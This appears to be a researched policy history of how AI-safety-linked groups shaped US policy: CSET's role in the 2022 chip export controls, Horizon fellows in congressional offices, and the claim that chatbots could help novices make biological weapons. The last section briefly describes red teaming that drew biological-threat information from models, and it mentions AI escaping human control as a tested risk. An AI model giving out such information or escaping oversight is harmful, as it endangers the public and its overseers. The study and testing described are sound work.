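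The idea of an AI race with China has spread beyond Schmidt's network. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that China's 2030 goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Beijing's AI. Schmidt's commission cannot have originated the idea, since Congress wrote competitiveness into its mandate in 2018, but it gave legislators a detailed programme to go with it. Whether there is a single race is now disputed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on Chinese industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines. If so, a policy that judges success by who has the strongest model may be using the wrong measure. The Special Competitive Studies Project seems to have noticed, since its *Sitemap* (2026) lists a headline that refers to "China's Different Race", though another post from the same year,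 on AI agents, is titled "The Governance Race We Must Not Lose".

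## Georgetown's CSET and the 2022 chip export controls

In January 2019 Jason Matheny, who also served on Schmidt's commission, became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Researchers there argued that computing power, or compute, is the input to AI that a state can most easily control. Several of them took White House posts in 2021, and on 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. A donor worried about catastrophic risks from AI had paid for nearly all of CSET's work, and CSET's people and papers did influence the rule. But the rule went well beyond what the papers proposed, and officials justified it mainly on military grounds, so it can't be attributed simply to the AI safety community.

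### The centre and its donor

Open Philanthropy launched CSET with $55 million over five years. Matheny had run IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organization, and Open Philanthropy checked privately that people in defence and intelligence respected him. The founding team included veterans of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown cybersecurity scholar, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

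Two more grants followed in 2021, of $8 million in January and, according to Open Philanthropy, $38.9 million in August. Press accounts usually give a total of $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which seems to combine the launch grant with the $42 million reported in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya. The three grants in Open Philanthropy's database add up to nearly $102 million. Other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) lists a later grant of $275,000.

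Open Philanthropy's reasons for its first grant to CSET are in some tension with the 2022 export controls. In *Georgetown University* (2019), its staff wrote that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents, and feared that pursuing it single-mindedly could make arms races more dangerous. They also worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security. Its researchers' later moves into government did fit one of CSET's goals, which was to prepare staff and students for key roles in policymaking.

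### Why computing power

CSET's main idea, as Buchanan put it in 2020, is that modern AI systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. CSET calls this combination the "AI triad". Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that Washington should focus on computing power instead of data. A government can hardly keep algorithms and data from a rival, because anyone can copy them across a border in seconds. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and only a few factories can make the best ones.

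The evidence that computing power mattered so much was fairly new. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, some of whom later founded Anthropic, published "scaling laws" showing that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. Buchanan said in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that this paper and the GPT-3 model had convinced him and others about to join the Biden administration that computing power was important.

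Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET, worked out where governments could intervene. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, as a key constraint on China. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, extended the argument to chipmaking equipment in general. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled over 90 per cent of that market and China about 2 per cent. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries refused to sell, China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when weighted for the quality of the chips.

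*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) set out the fullest version of the plan, which aimed to keep China dependent on imported chips. A country that cannot make advanced chips has to buy them, and sellers can then refuse particular customers, such as the military or the builders of surveillance systems, while serving everyone else. Khan therefore wanted to deny China chipmaking machines but "broadly permit" sales of chips for peaceful commercial use. He also favored these sales for commercial reasons, since a broad ban could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the roughly $15 billion a year that China spent on subsidies.

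### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, before leading the RAND Corporation. Khan and Buchanan also arrived in 2021. Buchanan was a director for technology and national security and then the White House special adviser on AI, according to his introduction in *International AI Policy* (2024), a Center for Strategic and International Studies transcript. He later described himself, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and Tarun Chhabra as a small group in the White House who were all convinced of the importance of computing power. Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and CSET lists him as a co-author of a February 2020 paper on working with allies.

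Buchanan came to the White House on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which agencies use to fill posts that need rare skills. The same law covered the fellows Schmidt Futures helped fund. People on such loans usually stay on their home institution's payroll, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of the cost. The act alone therefore does not show who paid for a particular person.

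Buchanan's loan to the White House was funded differently from those fellowships. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny hired Buchanan, that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and that the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. On this evidence, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his White House work.

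Critics can still object that Buchanan came from a centre that depended on one donor. Senator Ted Cruz had argued in 2024 that officials on such loans might shape policy to suit their organizations' funders. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship, followed every legal and ethical requirement, and reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them, which probably explains part of this case but not all of it. Buchanan says his interest in AI began around 2015, before CSET existed, but that he formed his conviction about computing power between 2018 and 2020, when he was partly working there.

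### What the rule did

*The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) divides the October 2022 rule into five parts. The rule barred anyone from supplying the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and it restricted American equipment for making advanced chips. It stopped American citizens and companies from servicing advanced Chinese chip factories, and it blocked American parts for China's chip equipment makers. Finally, it restricted foreign-made goods for Chinese supercomputers and for 28 companies that had supported military computing.

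The 2022 controls used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so Washington could claim control over every advanced AI chip.

Officials took up parts of Khan's 2021 paper in the rule and departed from it elsewhere. Both the paper and the rule base their limits for factories on "node", the generation of manufacturing technology, which is measured in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

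| Subject | Khan's proposal, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese factories | Presume denial, with a cut-off at 45, 28, 16 or 5 nm | Presumed denial for logic chips at 16/14 nm or below |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt them under conditions | Case-by-case licences |
| Allies | Act together | The United States acted first, alone |
| Chips made abroad | Apply the foreign direct product rule sparingly | Applied it to all advanced AI chips |
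| AI chips for civilian buyers | Permit sales | Presumed denial for every buyer in China |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No new control |

The 2022 controls differ most from Khan's plan in their treatment of civilian buyers. His plan depended on telling military buyers from civilian ones, and the Biden administration decided that it could not do this. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the armed forces can draw on whatever commercial companies develop. The United States had already tried to separate the two in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon chips to a Chinese military university. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the university went on building leading supercomputers with the banned chips, which shell companies bought on the military's behalf.

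### The A100 and the A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials added the data-exchange requirement because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. A chip in a games console may calculate very fast but mostly works alone, so the requirement left such chips on sale.

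According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100, then its standard chip for AI data centres, could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and had links of 600 gigabytes per second. The chip was slightly over the first limit and exactly at the second, so Nvidia needed a licence, which the government would refuse by default. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same calculating speed but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. This was below the second limit, so Nvidia could sell the chip without a licence. The Commerce Department later judged that such modified chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Allen, 2025).

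In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test. It instead scored each chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and controlled any chip that scored 4,800 or more. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 scores the same, because Nvidia had slowed only its links, so it now needed a licence too.

A company could still have tried to avoid the controls by cutting the processor in half and selling two smaller chips that scored 2,496 each. The department therefore added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. The A100's processor measures about 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. Half the processor would have half the score and half the area, so its density would still exceed the new limit of 5.92, which applied to chips scoring at least 1,600. The 1,600 figure applied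 only in combination with a density test, although CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the revision as lowering the limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

Buchanan now says he would have used the density measure in 2022. The mistake shows a general weakness of numerical thresholds, since Nvidia could design a chip around the number. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned chips around a limit to keep supplying AI developers, she would control the new chips the next day. In 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI processors.

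### From the diffusion rule to remote access

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a separate regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set terms for AI chip exports to most of the world. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Gregory Allen called it the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since the 2022 controls. The Trump administration rescinded it within months (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2025). Press accounts sometimes confuse the two regulations. A Washington Examiner article, for example, describes Buchanan's work on chip controls against China and then reports that Trump rescinded the rule. Trump rescinded the diffusion framework, and the 2022 controls stayed in force.

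The second Trump administration has applied the 2022 controls erratically. In early 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 revision. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, the government told Nvidia that these sales broke existing limits on supplying supercomputers. That summer the administration reversed the restriction. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter in which security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep". According to Sinica Podcast's *Paul Triolo on Nvidia*, Trump announced on 8 December that he would approve sales of the much stronger H200 to vetted Chinese customers.

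In the meantime, Chinese companies could rent computing time on chips they could not buy. Khan had described in January 2021 how a Chinese firm could set up an American shell company and buy cloud services, and export law would not apply because no chip crossed a border. He suggested requiring a licence for large purchases of computing time wherever exporting the same chips would have needed one. The 2022 rule did not close this gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

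Both schemes use licences and apply only to large amounts of computing. But they are nearly six years apart, and many others, including CNAS (2023), pointed out the gap in between. CSET's influence on the 2026 rule is *possible* at most.

### Would the 2022 rule have come anyway?

The rival explanation is that competition with China would have produced the rule regardless of who worked in the White House. The first Trump administration had used export controls to try to cut off the supply of semiconductors to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company (Bown 2021). In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. Khan cited that measure as proof that his own proposal could work, so CSET borrowed the main legal tool of 2022 from Trump's officials.

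Senior Biden officials gave similar accounts. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that Trump's team had started the technology restrictions and his own had built them into a full strategy. Alan Estevez, who ran the export control bureau, presented the rule as part of a wider review of policy towards China. He said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that its actions were "purely about national security".

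Three weeks before the rule appeared, Sullivan had also announced a doctrine that seemed to call for such a rule, in a speech to Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The new aim for technologies such as advanced chips, quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This was more ambitious than the lead of at least two generations in chips that Schmidt's commission had asked for.

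Sullivan's staff may have helped to form the doctrine, which would weaken it as evidence for the rival explanation. Buchanan says the small group began making its case in 2021, when the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the world's attention, and that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope". Chhabra publicly explained the strategy a week before the rule came out, at an event recorded by Brookings (2022). It is unclear who first proposed the wording about the lead.

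Comparisons with other governments offer a little evidence of the experts' influence. In late 2022 the Dutch government had still not accepted the American limit of 16/14 nm, and Rasser and Wolf suggest that it saw ordinary chipmaking tools as too indirect a threat. But the Netherlands was also less of a rival to China, so its hesitation is weak evidence of what experts can do. The second Trump administration is a better comparison because the country and its rival were the same. It approved sales of the H200 and then restricted remote access, and Sullivan was surprised that it had loosened the chip controls at all. Competition with China can evidently justify either selling or withholding advanced chips, depending on who advises the president. This is close to Haas's point that experts can tell a government what its interests are.

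The group's part in the 2022 rule is *documented*, since Buchanan, an official who took part, has described it, though he has reason to give his colleagues credit. It is *probable* that CSET's papers supplied several provisions, especially the presumption of denial for Chinese factories and the separate treatment of foreign-owned ones. Some tightening of the controls on chipmaking equipment would most likely have happened without the papers. It is harder to argue this for the countrywide ban on AI chips, because officials defined it by the features that matter for training large models and issued it almost two months before the release of ChatGPT, when few people in government cared about such models.

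### Military power and AI safety

The Commerce Department justified the rule by saying that China could use the chips to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Estevez mentioned radar, missile guidance and surveillance.

The staff who had pushed for the rule were thinking at least as much about AI itself. Tarun Chhabra, who by then worked for Anthropic, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. But he said people found it easiest to understand that the chips went into computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design, which was true, though not on a scale that export controls would really affect. Buchanan defends the public justification as completely true and says the controls made sense without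 any belief in artificial general intelligence.

Officials therefore had a stronger reason for the controls than the one they emphasized, but that reason was national power. They expected advanced AI to matter in cyber operations and in competition with China, and they wanted the United States to stay ahead. By contrast, the AI safety community's distinctive fear is that AI systems might escape human control, or that competing developers might neglect safety to win.

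That fear does appear in Khan's 2021 paper, in a boxed proposal on AI governance. He suggested that governments first require sellers to report who was buying AI chips and how many. They could then restrict developers with military uses in mind and those whose unsafe or unethical handling of AI might cause a "race to the bottom". The 2022 rule instead treated every Chinese buyer alike, so a Chinese laboratory could not get the chips by being careful. It also placed no safety conditions on American laboratories. CSET's safety motive helps explain why a donor paid for the research, but the regulation shows little sign of it.

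A lead over China could still improve safety if the United States used the extra time to be careful. In an interview, Buchanan agreed that a lead in computing power only gives a country time, but he mostly wanted the government to use that time to bring AI into military and intelligence work. This is close to the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had worried about when it founded CSET.

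The ban may also have made AI harder to govern later. CNAS warned in 2023 that because the ban covered even harmless commercial uses, it could damage American companies' dominance of the chip market, which would weaken the government's future ability to control dangerous AI systems through their hardware. Khan's original plan carried less of that risk because it would have let civilian buyers in China keep buying American chips.

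## Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Only a handful of people moved from CSET to the White House in 2021. Remco Zwetsloot, a member of CSET's launch team, set out to bring more technical specialists into policy work. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants to CSET knew the technology well but had no policy experience, so hiring them was risky, and there were few programmes he could send them to. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years.

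Critics think Horizon lets one donor put its own people inside Congress, while supporters think it gives free help to offices that badly need it. Both could be right. There is good evidence of where the fellows worked and who paid them, but very little evidence of what they changed.

### How the fellowship works

Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), sets out four steps:

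1. Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and complete a short paid work test. They need no policy experience, but competitive candidates usually know their technology well.
2. From January to March, fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. They finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.
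3. In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive more than one offer.
4. Fellows start full-time work, typically in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host organization supervises and directs what they do.

In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows earned $70,000. For 2027 Horizon offers $130,000 to fellows and $78,000 to junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks. A new senior grade, for people with about twelve or more years of experience, pays at least $190,000. Every fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development.

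In a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) found early Horizon fellows working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others had worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Horizon has since listed the Commerce Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the House committee on China among its hosts.

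### Money and growth

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022. Zwetsloot ran the project as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until Horizon became a separate organization. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year on its own. Support from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna grew after the split. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

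By January 2026, Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was training its largest cohort yet, another 35, according to a job notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). At the middle-grade pay offered for 2027, a cohort of 35 would cost about $5.3 million a year in salaries and stipends alone. In 2025, Horizon also began a part-time Career Accelerator, which gives mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people looking for work in AI policy. It planned to award more than $1 million a year in these grants.

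### The 2023 investigations and Cruz's letters

Politico's October 2023 article criticized Open Philanthropy's network, including Horizon, on two grounds. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network's focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would protect the leading developers from competition. Moskovitz was an early investor in one of those developers, Anthropic, though he promised to put any returns into his philanthropy.

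The story became simpler as other journalists retold it. In Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that the fellows were directly influencing policy. The article did not mention Horizon or the replies from the host offices, several of which had told Politico that senators or senior staff made the decisions. The network extended beyond Horizon. In Semafor, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism.

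On 1 July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department about staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. President Biden's executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. In his letter to the NSF, Cruz noted that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked who had done the rest of the work and suggested that outside groups might have supplied the staff.

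Cruz asked for the name, title, office and duties of everyone on loan, with copies of their agreements, by 15 July. His letter to the NSF did not name Horizon. It cited press reports that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments, and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were in effect shaping policy from inside. This went too far, because Moskovitz is a donor with investments in technology, not a technology company. Cruz also acknowledged in the letter that agencies might have completed their 180-day tasks by pausing other projects or giving existing employees more work. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, described those tasks as "all required actions", which made it seem harder to explain how the agencies had finished them.

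Cruz's complaint about transparency had better support. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2022 that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies used the loan programme. Cruz also noted that the NSF alone had asked for money to help support 1,630 positions under the programme.

### Whose interest counts?

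Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He described Horizon as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is imprecise in the same way as Cruz's, but according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow paid mainly by a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The programme must also exist primarily to educate the fellow, although an office with no AI expert probably wants a fellow mainly for the work.

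How the rule applies to Horizon depends on who counts as the funder and what counts as an interest. Horizon pays the fellow and takes no policy positions, so it formally has little interest for a fellow to serve. If Open Philanthropy counts as the funder, an AI fellow is working on a subject the funder cares about. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, denied that money motivated the organization, its funders or its grantees, but Stretton's objection covers policy aims as well as profits.

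Horizon defends the fellowship as "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Zwetsloot said Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, includes fellows who disagree about them, and does not steer anyone towards a particular congressional office. Horizon also says it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

In August 2022, before Horizon was independent, Open Philanthropy wrote in a document found by Politico that the programme would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. The wording about shared interests probably encouraged people who already had the donor's concerns to apply, though it does not prove that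 the programme tested applicants' beliefs. Horizon's own page about the fellowship no longer included that wording in 2023.

### Older fellowships have the same problem

Zwetsloot and Levine defended Horizon by pointing to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also bring outside specialists into Congress. TechCongress places early- and mid-career technologists who work on subjects such as cybersecurity and data privacy. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, 30 of whom had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Horizon reports that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government jobs, but that figure includes many employers besides Congress, so the two records are hard to compare.

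At AAAS, by contrast, more than 30 partner organizations choose and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps place them. This spreads the funding among many sponsors, but a sponsor may have a direct stake in its fellow's subject. Horizon puts an independent organization between the donor and the fellow, but it relied on a single donor for its first cohort.

The AAAS record also shows how weak disclosure was before Horizon existed. Senate supervisors must publicly report who pays an outside fellow and how much, and fellows must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared the AAAS alumni directory with Senate files for 2008 to 2018. Of 230 Senate placements, only 42 per cent had at least one of the two forms on file, and 30 per cent had both. The House required no such reports. Even a complete Senate form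 need only name the organization that pays the fellow, not that organization's donors, so it could name Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

### Did a fellow change a bill or a rule?

The best evidence of a fellow's influence would be an office's drafts or emails, or a statement from the member of Congress. Members sometimes make such statements. In 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski publicly thanked Benjamin Reinke for work on a large energy bill. The American Nuclear Society, which was paying Reinke $60,000 that year, endorsed the bill. The society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* later credited two of its fellows with work on the ADVANCE Act of 2024. These cases link fellows to named bills, but it's still unclear which sections the fellows wrote or whether the bills would have been different without them.

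The evidence about Horizon is weaker. Open Philanthropy wrote that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", and photographs show at least two of them inside the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that its fellow had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes provisions on AI research. The committee later hired that fellow full-time.

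The Washington Examiner's 2025 article came closest to linking Horizon fellows to a specific policy. It quoted Horizon's own profiles of two fellows. One had worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". The other had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, and studied how they might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both later received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that Horizon fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists favour, but do not identify a provision that either fellow changed.

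The newspaper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying top-end chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also drafted letters about Nvidia and China with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellow may have influenced it, but national security hawks also want export controls, so Banks had other reasons to propose it.

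Comparing offices with and without fellows would not settle whether fellows influenced policy, because fellows and offices choose each other. A senator who already plans an AI bill is more likely to want an AI fellow. Stronger evidence would come from comparing an office's drafts before and after a fellow arrived, or comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one and did not.

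Horizon's supporters have mostly measured fellows' careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, relied on interviews with fellows and other people in policy. It reported that every fellow had found a placement, but judged it too early to be confident about the fellowship's effect on their careers. It did not estimate effects on legislation.

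### Expertise and viewpoint

Fellows can supply expertise that could serve a senator of any opinion, such as what a model can do or how a chip limit would work. If they also persuade the office that catastrophic risks deserve attention before discrimination or lost jobs, they are supplying a viewpoint and changing what the senator is trying to achieve.

In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI, according to Irwin (2026) in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire what looked like the first such employee. Members got most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, through aides who also handled several other subjects.

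Some evidence suggests that Horizon's fellows hold a range of views. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI. Others had worked on unrelated subjects, including one who helped run the government's free COVID test programme. Raji, by contrast, described Open Philanthropy's wider network as ideologically homogeneous. A survey of fellows' views before and after their placements would be better evidence than the essays or Raji's impression.

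The scarcity of experts also makes it harder to separate their expertise from their views. An office with only one AI specialist will probably learn from that person which problems exist, whereas an office with five can notice when one of them favours a particular concern. Even if Horizon does not screen fellows for their beliefs, it can affect policy by choosing which subjects to staff. It concentrates on AI and biotechnology, and Open Philanthropy has programmes concerned with the dangers of both. Zwetsloot has said he hopes government will eventually have enough permanent experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

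### More programmes in 2026

Other organizations expanded similar programmes in 2026. More than 3,700 people applied to the policy fellowship of the Federation of American Scientists, whose earlier fellows Schmidt Futures had helped to fund. The federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) presented the fellowship as a response to dangerous AI systems, so the federation is more open than Horizon about having a viewpoint. Its fellows develop their own policy proposals. One proposed that federally funded research centres should check frontier models for the government, and that the government should publish its criteria for giving companies early access to them. If an agency later adopts such a plan, researchers will be able to compare the rule with the published proposal, which they can seldom do for a Horizon fellow's work inside a Senate office.

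GovAI, a think tank founded in 2016 that studies AI policy, announced a permanent Washington office on 13 November 2026. It had already brought fellows to the city for three months at a time, 13 in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, and it hoped to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens (GovAI, 2026). In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz had asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, then based in Britain, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024).

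GovAI also runs a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three cohorts had finished it by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December. The Senate's reporting rules for fellows on outside pay would not apply to students on a congressional payroll.

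## The claim that AI could help people make biological weapons

Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, and one of the AI safety community's most successful arguments in Washington involved both fields. The argument was that a chatbot could give an untrained person the expertise to make a biological weapon. The head of an AI company presented it to senators in July 2023, before anyone had published a controlled test of it. The first tests, in January 2024, found little or no effect. A much larger laboratory trial, published in February 2026, found no significant effect on whether novices completed the work. However, the models in that trial were already out of date, and during 2026 the company whose head had warned senators judged, mostly using its own definitions and tests, that its newest models could help someone make a known weapon.

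### From biosecurity research to the Senate

By 2023, biosecurity researchers had distinguished the danger that AI might explain known biological threats to more people from the danger that it might help experts design new ones. The first was the more obvious worry with chatbots, which are good at finding and explaining existing text. AI companies studied it by "red teaming", in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model. Red teams found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 would sometimes give out information relevant to biological threats, but they did not establish whether a determined person could have found the same information online.

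Jason Matheny, who had moved from CSET to the White House and then to RAND, raised similar concerns before the Senate in March 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a fuller public statement to a Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said that Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. He explained that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of the time could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to supply all of it within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

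Amodei described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings. He added that Anthropic had already briefed officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He had good reason to withhold details that might have helped an attacker. But without them, the senators could not see how Anthropic had tested the models or what it had compared them with, so they had to rely on his authority. Members of both parties were alarmed anyway, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

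He asked Congress to require safety tests before companies released new models, with priority for biological and other national security risks. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, oversee the tests. He said the same tests could also cover bias, privacy and the ability of AI systems to escape human control.

### Why officials took it up

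Amodei was unusually open about why he concentrated on this kind of risk. He divided the dangers of AI into short-term ones, such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones, such as biological misuse, and long-term ones, including threats to all of humanity. He said the long-term dangers "might sound like science fiction" and were too abstract and distant to make policy about easily. He thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, through nearer risks that would "serve as practice for them". His reasoning shows that a leading member of the network had thought about which of its concerns government could act on. It doesn't mean that he exaggerated the biological risk, which he called one of Anthropic's greatest concerns.

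The claim about biological weapons was easy to explain to officials because they already knew the danger. An international treaty had banned such weapons since the 1970s, and the American defence, homeland security and health departments already had staff working on biological attacks. Officials remembered the anthrax letters of 2001 and had just lived through a pandemic. They also knew of would-be attackers who had failed for lack of knowledge, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members did not understand the bacterium they were trying to use. An official could believe that AI might supply such knowledge without believing that AI would ever act on its own. Tarun Chhabra had already found with the chip controls that a familiar weapons danger was the easiest to explain.

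Tests of biological risk became useful to groups with different concerns, because a defence official could read the results as an assessment of terrorism risk and a company could read them as a specific problem that a filter might solve.

Biological weapons are a familiar danger, but terrorists have rarely used them. One database of terrorism records 209,706 attacks in 50 years, of which only 36 were biological, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. People disagree about what this implies. A good AI adviser could make such attacks much more common if they are rare mainly because attackers lack knowledge, but better advice would change less if the main obstacles are the need for equipment, money, manual skill and secrecy.

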